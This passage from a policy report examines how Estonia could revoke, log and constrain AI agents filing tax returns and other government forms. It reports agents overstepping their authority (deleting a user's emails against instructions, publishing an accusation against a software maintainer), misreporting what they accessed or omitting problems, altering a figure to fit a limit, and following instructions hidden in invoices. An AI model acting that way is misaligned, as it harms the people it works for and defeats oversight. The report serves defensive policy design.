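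The restrictions on Russians and Belarusians in March 2022 stopped new cards from being issued. Existing holders kept theirs unless the police found a reason to cancel them, so a card issued just before the restriction could work until early 2027. A bill on identity documents would turn this approach into a general rule. According to its memorandum, the Riigikogu's *Isikut tõendavate dokumentide seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus*, the police would return an application unexamined if the applicant's country has a higher risk of money laundering or terrorist financing, or does not cooperate with Estonia on justice, security or law enforcement. Refusing new applicants is easy for officials because it interrupts nobody's business, but it does not affect people who already hold cards.

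### What revocation leaves in place

If the police cancelled Marta's card, her company would still exist and still owe VAT on the 20th. She would still be its owner and only board member, and she could act for it through a notary. Cancelling a card removes a convenient way of exercising authority, but not the authority itself, which comes from the business register.

Contracts and filings signed before a suspension also remain valid. Estonian digital signatures carry a time stamp, and Cybernetica explains that this kept old documents valid in 2017, because anyone could prove they were signed before the flaw became known. Without time stamps, a suspension would have cast doubt on years of contracts. But the same rule also protects documents a fraudster signed before the cutoff. The victim has to contest each one separately, and the time stamp will be evidence against the victim.

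A holder can also use one credential to set up other access, which may remain after that credential is cancelled. A Smart-ID account opened with the card has its own certificate, so whoever cancels the card must also check for that account and for any mandates the holder granted. An agent that had used Marta's login to give permissions to other programs could still use those permissions after losing the login.

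### How many actions fit into the delay

The damage before a cutoff depends on speed and delay:

actions before cutoff = rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

Detection time runs from the first bad action until somebody notices it. Decision time runs from then until somebody orders access stopped, and propagation time runs from that order until every service has enforced it.

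Suppose the three add up to two days. A person who makes 20 filings a day gets 40 through in that time. An agent that files 1,200 times an hour, or once every three seconds, gets 57,600 through. These rates are assumptions, but the gap between them is realistic for software that submits forms.

| Total delay | Person, 20 filings a day | Agent, 1,200 filings an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 40 | 57,600 |
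| One hour | about 1 | 1,200 |
| Two minutes | none | 40 |

To limit the agent to the same 40 filings, the state would have to notice the misuse, decide to suspend access and inform every service within two minutes. No office can do that, and Estonia has needed weeks or years to act on most offences by e-residents.

The number of filings prevented also depends on which part of the delay officials shorten. Suppose detection takes 24 hours, the decision 20 hours and propagation 4 hours. Replacing a published list with live queries would remove nearly all of the propagation time and prevent about 4,800 filings. Letting software suspend the agent on suspicion, with a human review afterwards, would remove the 20 hours and prevent 24,000. The remaining 28,800 occur before anyone notices the problem, and only better reading of the logs can reduce them.

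The rate is the only factor a state can fix in advance. If the tax board accepted no more than 20 filings a day from any agent code, the agent would make 40 in two days, the same as the person. With Marta's mandate, which allows one VAT return a month, it would make one. A cap like this works even if nobody notices the problem, so it probably helps more than any improvement in revocation. It is less useful against a criminal with thousands of agent codes that each stay below the limit.

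The formula also assumes a steady rate. Someone who expects to lose access will hurry, as Hekotek's fraudsters did when they made 52 transfers in two hours, and a cap matters most in that case.

### Copies, sub-agents and short-lived permissions

If ten copies of Marta's agent use the same key, they all depend on the same certificate, so revoking it stops all ten, including any that were working properly. Separate keys would let Marta stop only the faulty copy, but each key would need its own entry in the register, because a key that nobody recorded can't be withdrawn. The duplicated card keys of 2018 illustrate the risk, since cancelling one person's certificate would not have stopped the same key from working under another person's.

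Agents that hand work to other agents are harder to stop. AEGIS (2026), a draft specification with no official standing, points out that an agent may have active chains of sub-agents, or be partway through a multi-step process, when somebody revokes its access. Suppose each agent can pass on a permission that lasts 30 minutes. Marta's agent could authorise a second agent just before its own permission ran out, and the second could do the same for a third. Work could then continue for up to 90 minutes after Marta revoked access, enough for 1,800 filings at the assumed rate. If no permission could outlast the one it came from, the limit would be 30 minutes and 600 filings. A live check of the whole chain at each filing would reduce both numbers to almost nothing, but it would require more work from the receiving system.

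Marta's mandate forbids passing the permission on. This is simpler than allowing it and suits a monthly return, but it would be too strict for a travel agent or a large accounting firm.

Short-lived permissions expire without anyone's help, but access ends only if the system also stops issuing new ones. Commercial products show that this is easy to get wrong. Okta, an American company that sells login systems, offers a kill switch (an emergency stop) for AI agents. To stop an agent from getting new access tokens, an administrator has to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. Policy violations and strange behaviour do not trigger the switch automatically. In terms of the formula, such a switch shortens propagation but leaves detection and decision to people.

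A state can't reach the computer an agent runs on, so it has to act through the systems it controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that targets the resources an agent needs instead of the agent itself. The tax board could do the same by refusing requests from Marta's agent. The program might keep running on her laptop, but it could no longer file anything with the board.

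### Stopping the agent without locking out its owner

When an agent works through Marta's card, the only reliable way to stop it is to revoke her certificates, and with them her e-resident card. Replacing the card can take two months, so she would probably miss one or two VAT deadlines unless she had another way to log in. People in that position will hesitate to revoke them, as the Estonian state did for 65 days in 2017 for much the same reason.

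A separate agent identity removes the dilemma. In the design Ilves describes, Marta could suspend the agent code and file the next return herself an hour later. This is perhaps the best argument for the agent code, and it holds even if critics are right that registration doesn't make an agent safe.

The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) lists "revocable authority" among the safeguards for Aruait, its project on agents in public services. This means that people must be able to withdraw permissions and that services must then prevent further actions under them. As of late October 2026 this was still a principle, and RIA had not published a design for an emergency stop, a rule on who may use it, or a maximum delay. The agent register itself is part of the economy ministry's bill. If services kept checking the register for suspended codes, changing one entry could stop an agent everywhere.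 Services that checked the code only when Marta first connected her agent would miss a later suspension.

A useful stop would come in several sizes.

| What stops | Who could order it | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's key | The owner | The owner's login and other agents |
| One person's agent code | The owner, or an authority that suspects misuse | The owner's login and any human accountant |
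| Every agent that uses a faulty product | RIA | All other agents, and all people |
| Every agent | The government | All people |

Suspending a whole software product would have been a suitable response in July 2026, when a bookkeeping connector reversed incoming payments for some hours. But this works only for filings that name the software. Suspending every agent would be tolerable only while people could still do the work by hand. In 2017, Estonia found that most services using its ID card no longer had a paper alternative. The ordinary web form for VAT returns may also disappear if most companies leave their returns to agents for ten years.

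Suspending an agent should be easier than restarting it. Marta should be able to stop her agent with one tap, or by phone if she has lost her computer. Restarting it should require her signature on a separate device, because an agent that controls her browser could otherwise switch itself back on. The tax board should be allowed to suspend an agent before making inquiries, as the police can with e-residents, since losing an agent for a day does its owner little harm. False alarms will be common around the 20th of each month, when thousands of agents file at once.

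Suspending an agent can leave a task half finished. If Marta's agent has submitted the return but not paid the €960, she needs to know that before the deadline, so the notice of suspension should list the steps the agent had completed. The agent should also get a clear refusal, because software that receives only a vague error may try again thousands of times or look for another way in, such as a password for Marta's own account saved on the same laptop. Revoking the agent code would not stop it from using that password.

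## Audit logs: recording and reading what was done

After Marta stops her agent, she and the tax board still have to use audit logs to find out what it did. These logs record who did what, when and under which authority. Estonia has put more effort into protecting them from tampering than into reading them, and agents will make them harder to read.

### How X-Road preserves a message

When the tax board asks the business register about Marta's board seat, both sides sign what they send and keep copies of the signed messages. Neither can deny what it sent, because the other has a message that only the sender's key could have signed. If either edits or deletes its own copy, the other still has the original.

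Because a signature does not prove when it was made, an outside time-stamping authority signs the message's hash together with the time. By default, each server sends one batch a minute, covering every message since the last batch, according to *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road* from NIIS, the Nordic institute that develops the software. A server therefore needs at most 1,440 stamps a day, however many messages it handles. If the time-stamping service fails, the server keeps working for up to four hours by default.

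These records make good evidence only if the members look after them. According to X-Road, a server copies its messages to archive files every six hours and, by default, deletes them from its database after 30 days. After that, the evidence depends on an administrator moving the archive files to safe storage. Members can also choose to log only message headers, or nothing. NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7* warns that nobody can later verify a header-only log or use it as evidence, because the signature covers the whole message.

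Reading the log is also slow. NIIS's *X-Road Logs Explained* notes that any check of the message log requires manual work by the server's administrator. Manual checks are fine for an occasional court case, but they won't reveal an agent submitting 1,200 faulty returns an hour.

### Linking each entry to the one before

Signatures and time stamps protect individual messages. To protect a whole log, including the order of its entries, a system can store with each entry a hash that also depends on the entry before it. A simple formula can stand in for a real hash here:

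link = (10 × previous link + amount) mod 97

"Mod 97" again means the remainder after division by 97, and the first entry uses 0 as its previous link. Suppose the tax board logs three of Marta's VAT returns this way, and somebody later changes February's amount from €960 to €700.

| Return | Original amount | Stored link | Link recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | €960 | 87 | 21 |
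| March | €940 | 64 | 83 |
| April | €980 | 68 | 64 |

If the forger changes only the amount, February's stored link no longer matches. If the forger corrects that link too, March's is wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate every link and end with 64, so the method works only if an outsider has kept the number 68.

The toy formula is easy to cheat. For example, a February amount of €1,057 also gives 87. Nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute that gives the same result with a modern hash function.

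Estonia has used linked time-stamping of this kind since 2012 through KSI, a system from the Estonian company Guardtime. It protects several state registers, including those for health, property and court records. The system combines hashes from many users into a single value, and Guardtime has printed such values in newspapers, so an old entry that was later changed would no longer match the printed record.

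Linking entries does not prove they were true when the system wrote them. If a program submits €9,600 instead of €960, the log will preserve the wrong amount. An intact log of the service used in the 2021 photo theft would wrongly show 286,438 people fetching their own photos. Linking also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

### The Data Tracker

Estonians can read part of the record themselves through the Data Tracker (Andmejälgija), which shows which agencies have looked up their data, when and for what purpose. It has been on the state portal since 2017 and in the state's phone app since the end of 2025.

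The logs stay in the databases that record them. When a person opens the tracker, the portal sends that person's code to each connected database, which searches its own log and returns the matching entries. RIA's *Data tracker* explains that RIA supplies the specification and each database owner has to build the service that answers these requests.

Connecting to the tracker has been voluntary, so few database owners have done it. *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks* (Tähismaa, 2026) reports 22 connected databases out of more than 300. A person who finds nothing in the tracker therefore can't tell whether nobody looked at their data or the database isn't connected.

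On 26 November 2026 the government approved a bill to make the tracker compulsory, but Parliament still has to pass it. The July draft, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), sets a start date of 1 January 2028 and covers every database connected to X-tee, except those that hold no Estonian personal codes and those that exist to carry out international agreements. People could see entries for three years, unless a database's own rules set a shorter period. RIA would supervise.

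Under the draft, the agency that asked for the data submits the entry. The reason given in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri* (Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues, 2026), the official explanation of the draft, is that this agency knows why it asked. But this also lets an agency that misuses data describe its own purpose. When a private company receives the data, the database that released it writes the entry, so the record doesn't depend on the company's willingness or software. The second arrangement suits AI agents better, since the state can't control what a program on Marta's laptop records.

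Even a compulsory tracker would leave gaps:

- An agency can withhold an entry while the law restricts access to it, for example during a criminal investigation. The agency makes that decision, not RIA, and the entry has to appear once the restriction ends.
- The draft concerns data exchanged between databases. The finance ministry's IT centre asked for more in RmIT's *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamis-kavatsusele* (2025), which argues that the tracker should also cover agencies' own officials.
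- Only natural persons can use it. Marta could see that someone had looked her up, but probably not that someone had opened her company's VAT returns.

Some agencies have been slow to let people see their queries. The justice ministry gave investigators automated access to the enforcement register, through which authorities request bank data, on the condition that account holders could see the queries from 1 October 2026. The tax board and the bailiffs connected to the tracker in time. The police and the Internal Security Service did not, and the ministry had their access closed later that month, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). This condition is a stronger incentive than a deadline in a law, because an agency that does not show its queries loses access to the data. A state could apply the same condition to firms that run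 agents for many clients.

### Lookups without cause

In summer 2025 an inspection had already found that Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit had used the enforcement register to obtain people's and companies' bank statements without an adequate legal basis or the account holders' consent. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, cut off the unit's access. Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026) reports that the interruption lasted more than a year. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, called the cutoff disproportionate. Parliament eventually approved rules on when the unit may request bank data.

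Reading the log entries one at a time would probably not have exposed this. Each entry would have shown an authority that investigates money laundering requesting bank records, which looks normal. The problem was the legal basis, and it took someone who knew the law to notice it.

Snooping by individuals is easier to recognise, provided somebody looks. In 2018 a hospital in The Hague found that 85 employees had opened a television personality's medical record without needing to, and it gave them warnings. The next year the Dutch data protection authority fined the hospital €460,000, which a court later reduced to €350,000. The hospital had logged who opened which record, but the authority found that it did not check the log regularly enough and that staff could get in without a two-factor login. The snooping was probably more likely to be noticed because the patient was famous than if the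 patient had been an employee's neighbour or former husband.

A log can also contain too little to identify who misused a record. In the early 1990s, a Finnish nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at her hospital had read her patient file. The hospital's system kept only the five most recent viewings of a file, and it recorded the department, not the person. She lost in the Finnish courts because she could not prove that anyone had looked without cause. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had violated her right to private life by failing to secure her file against unauthorised access.

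The tracker lets people read the logs of who accessed their own data, and they have the most reason to check. Plantera argues in *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* that this deters officials from misuse. Pakosta has said that the tracker helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). That seems believable, though she is the minister promoting the bill.

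But people have to log in, scroll through the entries and recognise the suspicious one. A patient can easily spot the name of a hospital she has never visited, but people are less likely to recognise that an investigator relied on a doubtful reading of the law to request their bank statements. Agencies therefore need to read their own logs too, and RIA offers an application that lets their internal auditors check queries. Software could screen the queries first. If a tax official opened Marta's file when no audit, complaint or late return was pending, the system could prompt the official for a reason the same day.

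### What an agent's entry should hold

One principle of Aruait, the Estonian Information System Authority's project on agents in public services, is that people can find out what an agent did and under which authority. The project leaves the details to analysis and testing. An agent with its own code and the mandate described earlier filed Marta's February return, and the tax board's log entry could look like this:

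| Field | Entry | How the tax board knows |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 March 2027, 14:02 | Its own clock |
| Principal | Marta's company, with Marta as the responsible person | The mandate and the business register |
| Agent | Marta's agent code and the key it used | It checked the key |
| Software | Name and version of the program | The agent's own statement |
| Mandate | VAT returns for 2027, €700 to €1,200, in force at 14:02 | The register of mandates |
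| Data seen | January's VAT return | Its own record of what it sent |
| Action | Submitted February's return, €960 to pay, with a hash of the return | Its own system |
| Human approval | Not required, because the amount was within the limits | The mandate |
| Result | Accepted | Its own system |

The last column matters because the tax board checked some facts in the entry but only received one of them. If a buggy program reported a false version number, an investigator would need to know that nobody had verified it.

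The entry has to record the mandate as it stood when the agent acted. If Marta raised the limit to €1,500 in June, a reader in December who saw only the current mandate would misjudge what the agent had been allowed to do in March. The entry should also state that no approval was required, because an empty field could mean that somebody forgot to ask for one.

Logs should also record failed attempts. Suppose Marta's company has a good month and owes €1,440. The tax board refuses the return because it exceeds the agent's limit, and the agent, trying to complete its task, submits one for €1,200. If the log recorded only accepted returns, this would look like an ordinary filing, and a reader couldn't see that the agent had changed a tax figure to fit its permission.

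The "data seen" field can cover only what the tax board sent. The agent also read the company's books in e-Financials, the state's bookkeeping service, and may have passed them to a model on another company's servers. The bookkeeping service could log the reading, but no government system can record the transfer. To reconstruct the whole task, an investigator would have to match entries from the bookkeeping service, the tax board and the bank, which would be much easier if all three recorded the same mandate number. When the tax board queries the business register, it could also include the agent code alongside the user's identity.

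Marta's laptop may hold a fuller record of the agent's instructions and steps. This record could show her whether the error came from the books or the program, so she should keep it. The tax board shouldn't rely on it, because whoever controls the laptop can edit it.

Marta would naturally look in the Data Tracker to see what her agents had done, but Estonia's July draft bill on the tracker has no field for an agent code. The draft lists the names and personal codes of the person who looked up data and the person whose data it was. Sepp and colleagues write that the law itself has to list the personal data that the tracker handles. An agent code linked to Marta would presumably count as personal data, so adding it later could require another act of parliament. It would be simpler to settle this now, since the cabinet approved the agent code bill only two weeks before the tracker bill and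 both amend the Public Information Act.

### The entry a borrowed login leaves

If the agent works through Marta's own login, as Amorelli's tool does, the tax board's entry is much shorter. It shows that Marta logged in with Smart-ID at 14:01 and submitted a return for €960 at 14:02. The entry correctly records which credential was used, but anyone who reads it will wrongly conclude that Marta filed the return.

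The error does the most harm when something has gone wrong. If the return was false, Marta may truthfully say that the program did it, but an owner who typed in the false figure could say the same. The tax board can't use the log to tell the two apart, or to tell either of them from a thief who took over the session. It also can't use the log to trace the returns that a faulty program prepared.

Signatures, time stamps and linked hashes don't correct the misleading entry, and they make it harder for Marta to dispute because they show that the record hasn't been altered. The Finnish nurse's case was similar. The system recorded which department had opened the file, but the question was which person had.

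The correction has to happen before the system writes the entry, for example through the separate agent session suggested earlier. For returns already filed, Marta could declare that an agent had prepared them. The tax board should then add a new entry that refers to the old one, since editing the old one would break the chain. A later declaration is weaker evidence, but it would let the tax board find returns affected by a known fault.

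### Volume, privacy and who may search

Logging what agents file would add relatively few entries. If each of the 105,000 or so companies that submit the monthly payroll tax declaration had an agent, and each agent generated 20 entries a month, the total would be 2.1 million, less than 1% of X-tee's traffic in July 2026. But if the same agents asked the tax board every minute whether anything had changed, they would produce about 4.5 billion entries in a 30-day month, twelve times X-tee's July traffic, and almost all of them would record no change. The tax board could avoid most of these entries by notifying agents of changes and by combining repeated identical lookups into one daily entry.

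The loss of privacy from audit logs is a bigger problem than the price of storing them. An agent that handles someone's affairs would leave a timestamped record of sick notes, debts, court letters and benefit claims. The log would also show which software each person uses, so a criminal who knew of a flaw in one program could use the log to find everyone vulnerable.

Logs may also contain the data itself. An X-Road server stores whole messages by default, unencrypted unless the administrator turns encryption on. Leaving out the contents would protect privacy but destroy the evidence. NIIS describes a compromise in which a member logs full messages for some subsystems and only headers for others. A state could keep full records when an agent files or signs something and lighter ones when it only reads. The hash in the entry for Marta's return also protects privacy while preserving evidence.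 The tax board has the return on file, so the log only has to prove which version the agent submitted.

Estonia could also avoid building a central record of everyone's agents. The Data Tracker already lets people see entries from many databases while each database keeps its own log, and agent entries could work the same way. A thief who broke into one authority's log would then see only the agent's dealings with that authority. But the same agent code would appear in every log, so anyone who obtained several logs could link them. Estonian personal codes already make this possible for people, so agent codes would mostly add detail to an existing risk.

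Access to the logs should depend on what each searcher needs. Marta should see every entry about her agents. The tax board needs its own log to examine a return. RIA would need to search across authorities for a faulty product, but it would need only a count of affected returns and a way to notify their owners, not a list of names. The police may need one person's full trail for an investigation. A judge should decide whether they get it, because an agent's trail would reveal far more than a single register does.

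Each of these searches should leave an entry that the person can eventually read. The draft on the tracker rightly requires hidden entries to appear when the reason for secrecy ends, but it lets the searching agency decide when that is. An agency that would be embarrassed by a search has a reason to keep it hidden, so an outside body, such as the data protection inspectorate, should regularly check which entries remain hidden and why.

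## When an authorised agent does the wrong thing

Identity checks, mandates and a complete log can show that Marta's agent filed her February return with her permission, but not that the figure in it is right.

### How authorised agents go wrong

Some errors begin when an agent misreads or loses an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails she could archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much bigger, and the software apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting emails and did not stop when Yue messaged it from her phone,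 so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". If the instruction had dropped out of its memory, this reply does not reliably explain what went wrong. To reconstruct a mistake, an owner needs records from the systems the agent used.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts failures reported by users into types. The agent went beyond its task in 498 of them (7.5%) and took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking in another 276 (4.2%). In 52, it abandoned its role, for instance by rewriting a text when the user wanted only advice. Users complained about unnecessary questions 81 times. People are probably quicker to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question, so these figures are a better guide to what annoys users than to how often each error occurs.

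*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) links overstepping to autonomy, since an agent that works across several applications makes more decisions that nobody reviews. In 91 of its 261 cases, agents had more opportunity to act beyond the request. In one of these, the maintainer of a software project rejected a contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then went beyond its task by searching for information about the maintainer and publishing a post that accused him of discrimination.

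*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overstep, using 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases. Each task has an instruction from the user, criteria for finishing it, and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one task, for example, the agent may diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but may not post there from the user's account. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

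The agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the runs. The rate was lowest for the combination with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (10.5%) and highest for the one with GLM 5.3 (26.6%). Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high, 19.3% at low). The agents were about as likely to take an unauthorised action when it would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%).

Marta's monthly VAT return is routine and should be easier than the test tasks, which come from cases in which an agent had already overstepped and which each put some pressure on the agent. The rates therefore don't show how often her return would go wrong. The test environment also left every forbidden action technically possible, so the rates measure how well an instruction alone restrains an agent. An owner who writes "never file for more than €1,200" in the agent's instructions and relies on that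 is in the same position.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not consult the user. The simulated user refused any unauthorised proposal, so asking could directly prevent a violation. But the difference is only a correlation, and Marta would read such questions less carefully if they came often.

### Instructions hidden in documents

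An agent that reads documents may find text that a stranger put there to redirect it. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of an invoice as text, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. Marta's agent is exposed to this risk because it reads invoices from people she hardly knows.

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of malicious pressure. Some texts ordered the agent to do something unauthorised, and others misled it about what the user had allowed. The agents exceeded their authority in 17.6% of these runs, compared with 23.5% under ordinary pressures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority. A hostile command may also be easier to recognise as wrong than a tempting shortcut.

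That ranking could mislead a tax authority. Ordinary mistakes are usually random and sometimes harmless, but fraudsters choose the error that makes them money and can try to cause it at as many companies as they like. If hidden text worked only once in 50 attempts, an invoice containing it would redirect about 100 agents if sent to 5,000 companies. The real rate will change with each new model, and fraudsters can keep rewording the text until it works.

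### Problems the agent doesn't report

The hardest error for an owner to notice may be an omission in the agent's report. If Marta's agent can't open the folder with the company's purchase invoices, it may file the return without them and tell her only that it has filed it.

An assistant may also give a false account of what it can access. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. So if Marta asks her agent whether it opened the invoices, the answer may be unreliable.

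Owners can tell their agent to list every document it could not open. The tax board can't count on owners doing this, and it usually doesn't know which model prepared a return. It could add a required field in which the agent declares whether it had all the records for the month. An agent could still fill in the field wrongly, but missing records are harder to pass over when answering a direct question than when writing an open-ended report.

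### Why the limits belong with the receiving system

Kratt Nation, the Estonian working group's paper, puts an agent's limits in the receiving system, and ComplexDiscovery points out that this choice also affects what the agent's logs can later show. A tax board that enforces a limit can record which limit applied to a return and which attempts it refused. If the limit exists only in the instructions on Marta's laptop, the tax board's log can't show that the agent broke it.

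In a US article on AI agents and the law of agency, Desai (2026) similarly argues that client-server software can constrain an agent in ways arguably stronger than the law's discipline of a human agent. The agent's program (the client) can only send requests, and the tax board's computer (the server) controls how each one is handled. The law mostly deals with a dishonest accountant after the damage, through claims for compensation, whereas a server can refuse a return before it takes effect, whatever led the agent to file it.

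In the case of Yue's inbox, the lost instruction would have done no harm if the mail service had given the agent read-only access.

The argument has a limit, because the receiving system receives only the request, not the intention behind it. The tax board can tell that €9,600 is far too much for Marta's company, but not that she wanted to wait a week before filing, or that she meant the agent to leave an invoice out of the payment reminders rather than the tax return. Strict checks also fall hardest on honest businesses that have an unusual month. The checks therefore need to be strict where an error is expensive or permanent, and fairly loose elsewhere.

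### Six checks that already exist

A receiving system can make the following checks without determining whether a person or an agent is filing. Tax offices and company registers already use each of them in some form.

| Check | Existing example | Use on Marta's return |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with data the state holds | Estonian companies attach to the VAT return a list of trading partners with invoices of €1,000 or more in the month | Finds a sale that a client reported and Marta's agent left out |
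| Value limit | British businesses can correct small VAT errors on the next return, but must report larger ones separately, generally those above £10,000 | Holds any amount outside €700 to €1,200 |
| Rate limit per principal | One income tax return per person per year | Accepts one return a month, however many copies of the agent are running |
| Delay before an act takes effect | When directors apply to dissolve a company, Companies House publishes a notice and waits at least two months for objections | Holds a new bank account for refunds for a week |
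| Confirmation by another channel | Companies House has long posted a company's authentication code to its registered office | Sends a refund claim to Marta's phone for approval |
| Reversal | Estonian companies can correct a VAT return they have already filed | Lets the company recover tax it overpaid |

To see what these checks would catch, suppose Marta's company bills one client €4,000 a month and another €1,000. Its agent has the mandate described earlier, and the correct amount is again €960. The agent could go wrong in four ways.

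| What the agent does | What it files | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Marta tells it to leave a disputed €1,000 invoice out of the payment reminders, and it leaves the invoice out of the VAT return too | €720 to pay | The return goes through, and the client's list of purchases later reveals the missing sale |
| It obeys text hidden in an invoice and invents €20,000 of purchases | A refund of €3,840 | The mandate requires Marta's signature, and no supplier has reported the sale |
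| It notices a mistake in January's return and corrects it without asking | A correction | The mandate requires Marta's signature, even if the correction is right |
| It can't open the purchase invoices and doesn't mention this | €1,200 to pay | The return goes through, and the company overpays €240 |

The checks stop the two filings that look strange but not the two that look ordinary. The missing sale should still come to light later. Marta's client has the same filing deadline, so the tax board may accept her return before it receives the client's record of the sale. Comparing the returns is therefore mainly a way to find errors to reverse. It would miss the sale if the invoice were for €900, because the list only includes invoices from €1,000.

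The overpayment is the worst case for Marta, since no other company's records contradict it and the tax board has lost no money. The tax board could still notice when a company that normally buys about €1,000 of goods and services a month reports buying nothing, and ask whether the return is complete. A tax authority has less reason to build this check than one that finds unpaid tax. But if it asked only about errors that cost it money, owners would have good reason to distrust it and might be slower to let agents use its services.

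Some of these checks burden honest filers more than other checks do. Rate limits don't affect Marta because her company files only one return a month. Confirming a return takes her attention, but the burden is manageable if the tax board rarely asks. If 105,000 companies filed every month and the tax board questioned 2% of the returns, it would send 2,100 messages a month. Owners could answer most of these on their phones without involving an official.

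Delays make sense for payments the state makes. In the fraud on British tax accounts, a week's wait and a letter to the address the tax authority already had would have given the victims a chance to object before the refunds went out. Delaying ordinary VAT payments would achieve little, because a wrong payment to the tax board is easy to return. Delaying every refund would hurt exporters and new businesses, which often depend on refunds for cash, so the tax board could delay only those where the amount or the bank account is new.

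Reversing an agent's mistake is the easiest check, but some mistakes can't be undone. The company can correct a return and get €240 back. Nobody can recall tax records that an agent has sent to a stranger, and a person who misses the deadline for an appeal may lose the case. The Estonian Information System Authority's principles of Aruait include a way to intervene and correct errors. Before a service opens to agents, its designers could identify which actions can't be undone and require Marta's signature for those.

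### More filings, and longer ones

These checks deal with one return at a time. Agents also make filing easy, so a service may receive far more requests than its staff can handle, even if each one is proper.

The best evidence so far is a collection of cases in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which searched 12 countries, including Estonia, for services where demand had surged. It included a case only if there was evidence of a change in demand, a plausible way for AI to have caused it, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed it to AI. Of 2,288 candidate services, 84 met all three conditions. Government officials pointed to AI in 58 of the 84.

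Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI, and some letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Australia's government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Brazil has received AI-generated medical certificates from people claiming disability benefits. Of the 84 cases, 76 involved longer or more complicated requests, 50 involved more requests, and 42 involved both.

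Schmitz and colleagues caution that many things affect demand for public services, and that some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Officials also notice AI most easily in long texts. In 87% of the cases, the cause was easily produced, legally fluent writing that people then submitted by hand. The researchers found no clear evidence yet of agents navigating government websites. But a VAT return from Amorelli's tool would look the same as any other return, so this kind of filing could grow for some time before anyone attributed it to agents.

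Schmitz and colleagues consider court claims and tax returns among the most exposed services, because success is worth money and the difficulty of applying has kept people away. Marta's monthly VAT return is an exception. The form has fixed fields and the company needs only one return a month, so using more agents couldn't produce more valid returns. The exposure comes from the free text that officials accept around the return, such as objections, requests to postpone a debt and questions. An agent whose return has just been refused can write a ten-page objection in seconds, and a tax official has to read it.

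Governments responded in 56% of the cases. In 21 cases they introduced AI tools, for example to detect forged certificates or sort public comments. In 14 they made applying harder, and in 13 they changed the service itself, though only in small ways. Japan blocked some submissions to a public consultation based on their IP addresses. Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to work, but fees and in-person appointments deter poor people and those who struggle with computers more than they deter companies whose business is filing.

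Countries with a strong digital identity can limit requests per person, which is better than charging everyone. An address-based block stops everyone behind a shared connection and does little against a sender who uses many connections. A limit per principal applies to Marta's company wherever her agent runs. The tax board could also limit the length of an objection, or ask for the disputed amount and the reason in separate fields. This would help with the 4,000-page letters, which a cap on the number of requests would not prevent. The board would still have to let people explain complicated cases in full.

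### When software decides as well

A tax authority that receives more filings than its officials can read will want software to decide the simple ones. A 2026 Estonian bill on automated administrative decisions includes a right to a human official. If it becomes law, Marta's agent might file a return, a program might reject it, and the first person to look at the return or the rejection would be Marta or an official she contacts.

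The right matters more when the filer is also an agent. A program that rejects a return because €720 doesn't match a client's figures is correct about the numbers, but it can't detect that the client and Marta disagree about whether the work was delivered, whereas an official can ask. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software alone makes about individuals, but it doesn't protect companies, so the details of national law matter a good deal to a business like Marta's.

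Agents could also make the right to an official unworkable by overusing it. People seldom appeal over small sums because it takes time, but an agent could request an official after every refusal without taking any of its owner's time. Suppose 105,000 companies each file monthly, software refuses 1% of the returns, and every agent then asks for an official, who needs half an hour per case. The resulting 1,050 cases a month would take 525 hours, or the work of three to four full-time officials. At a refusal rate of 10%, they would take about 35 officials.

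The state could keep the right meaningful by requiring the principal, not the agent, to ask for the official. Marta could do this with one signature on her phone, after reading an explanation prepared by the agent. This adds an obstacle for people who find dealing with the state difficult, some of whom would appeal for the first time only because an agent made it easy. The obstacle is smaller than a fee, but anyone who can't use a phone would need another way to ask.

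Software that makes official decisions also needs to treat documents from agents as evidence, never as instructions. If a tax authority uses a language model to read objections, text hidden in an objection could redirect the model, just as text in an invoice could redirect Marta's agent. A safer design would have the model summarise the objection and leave the decision to fixed rules or an official.

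### Agents supplied by the state

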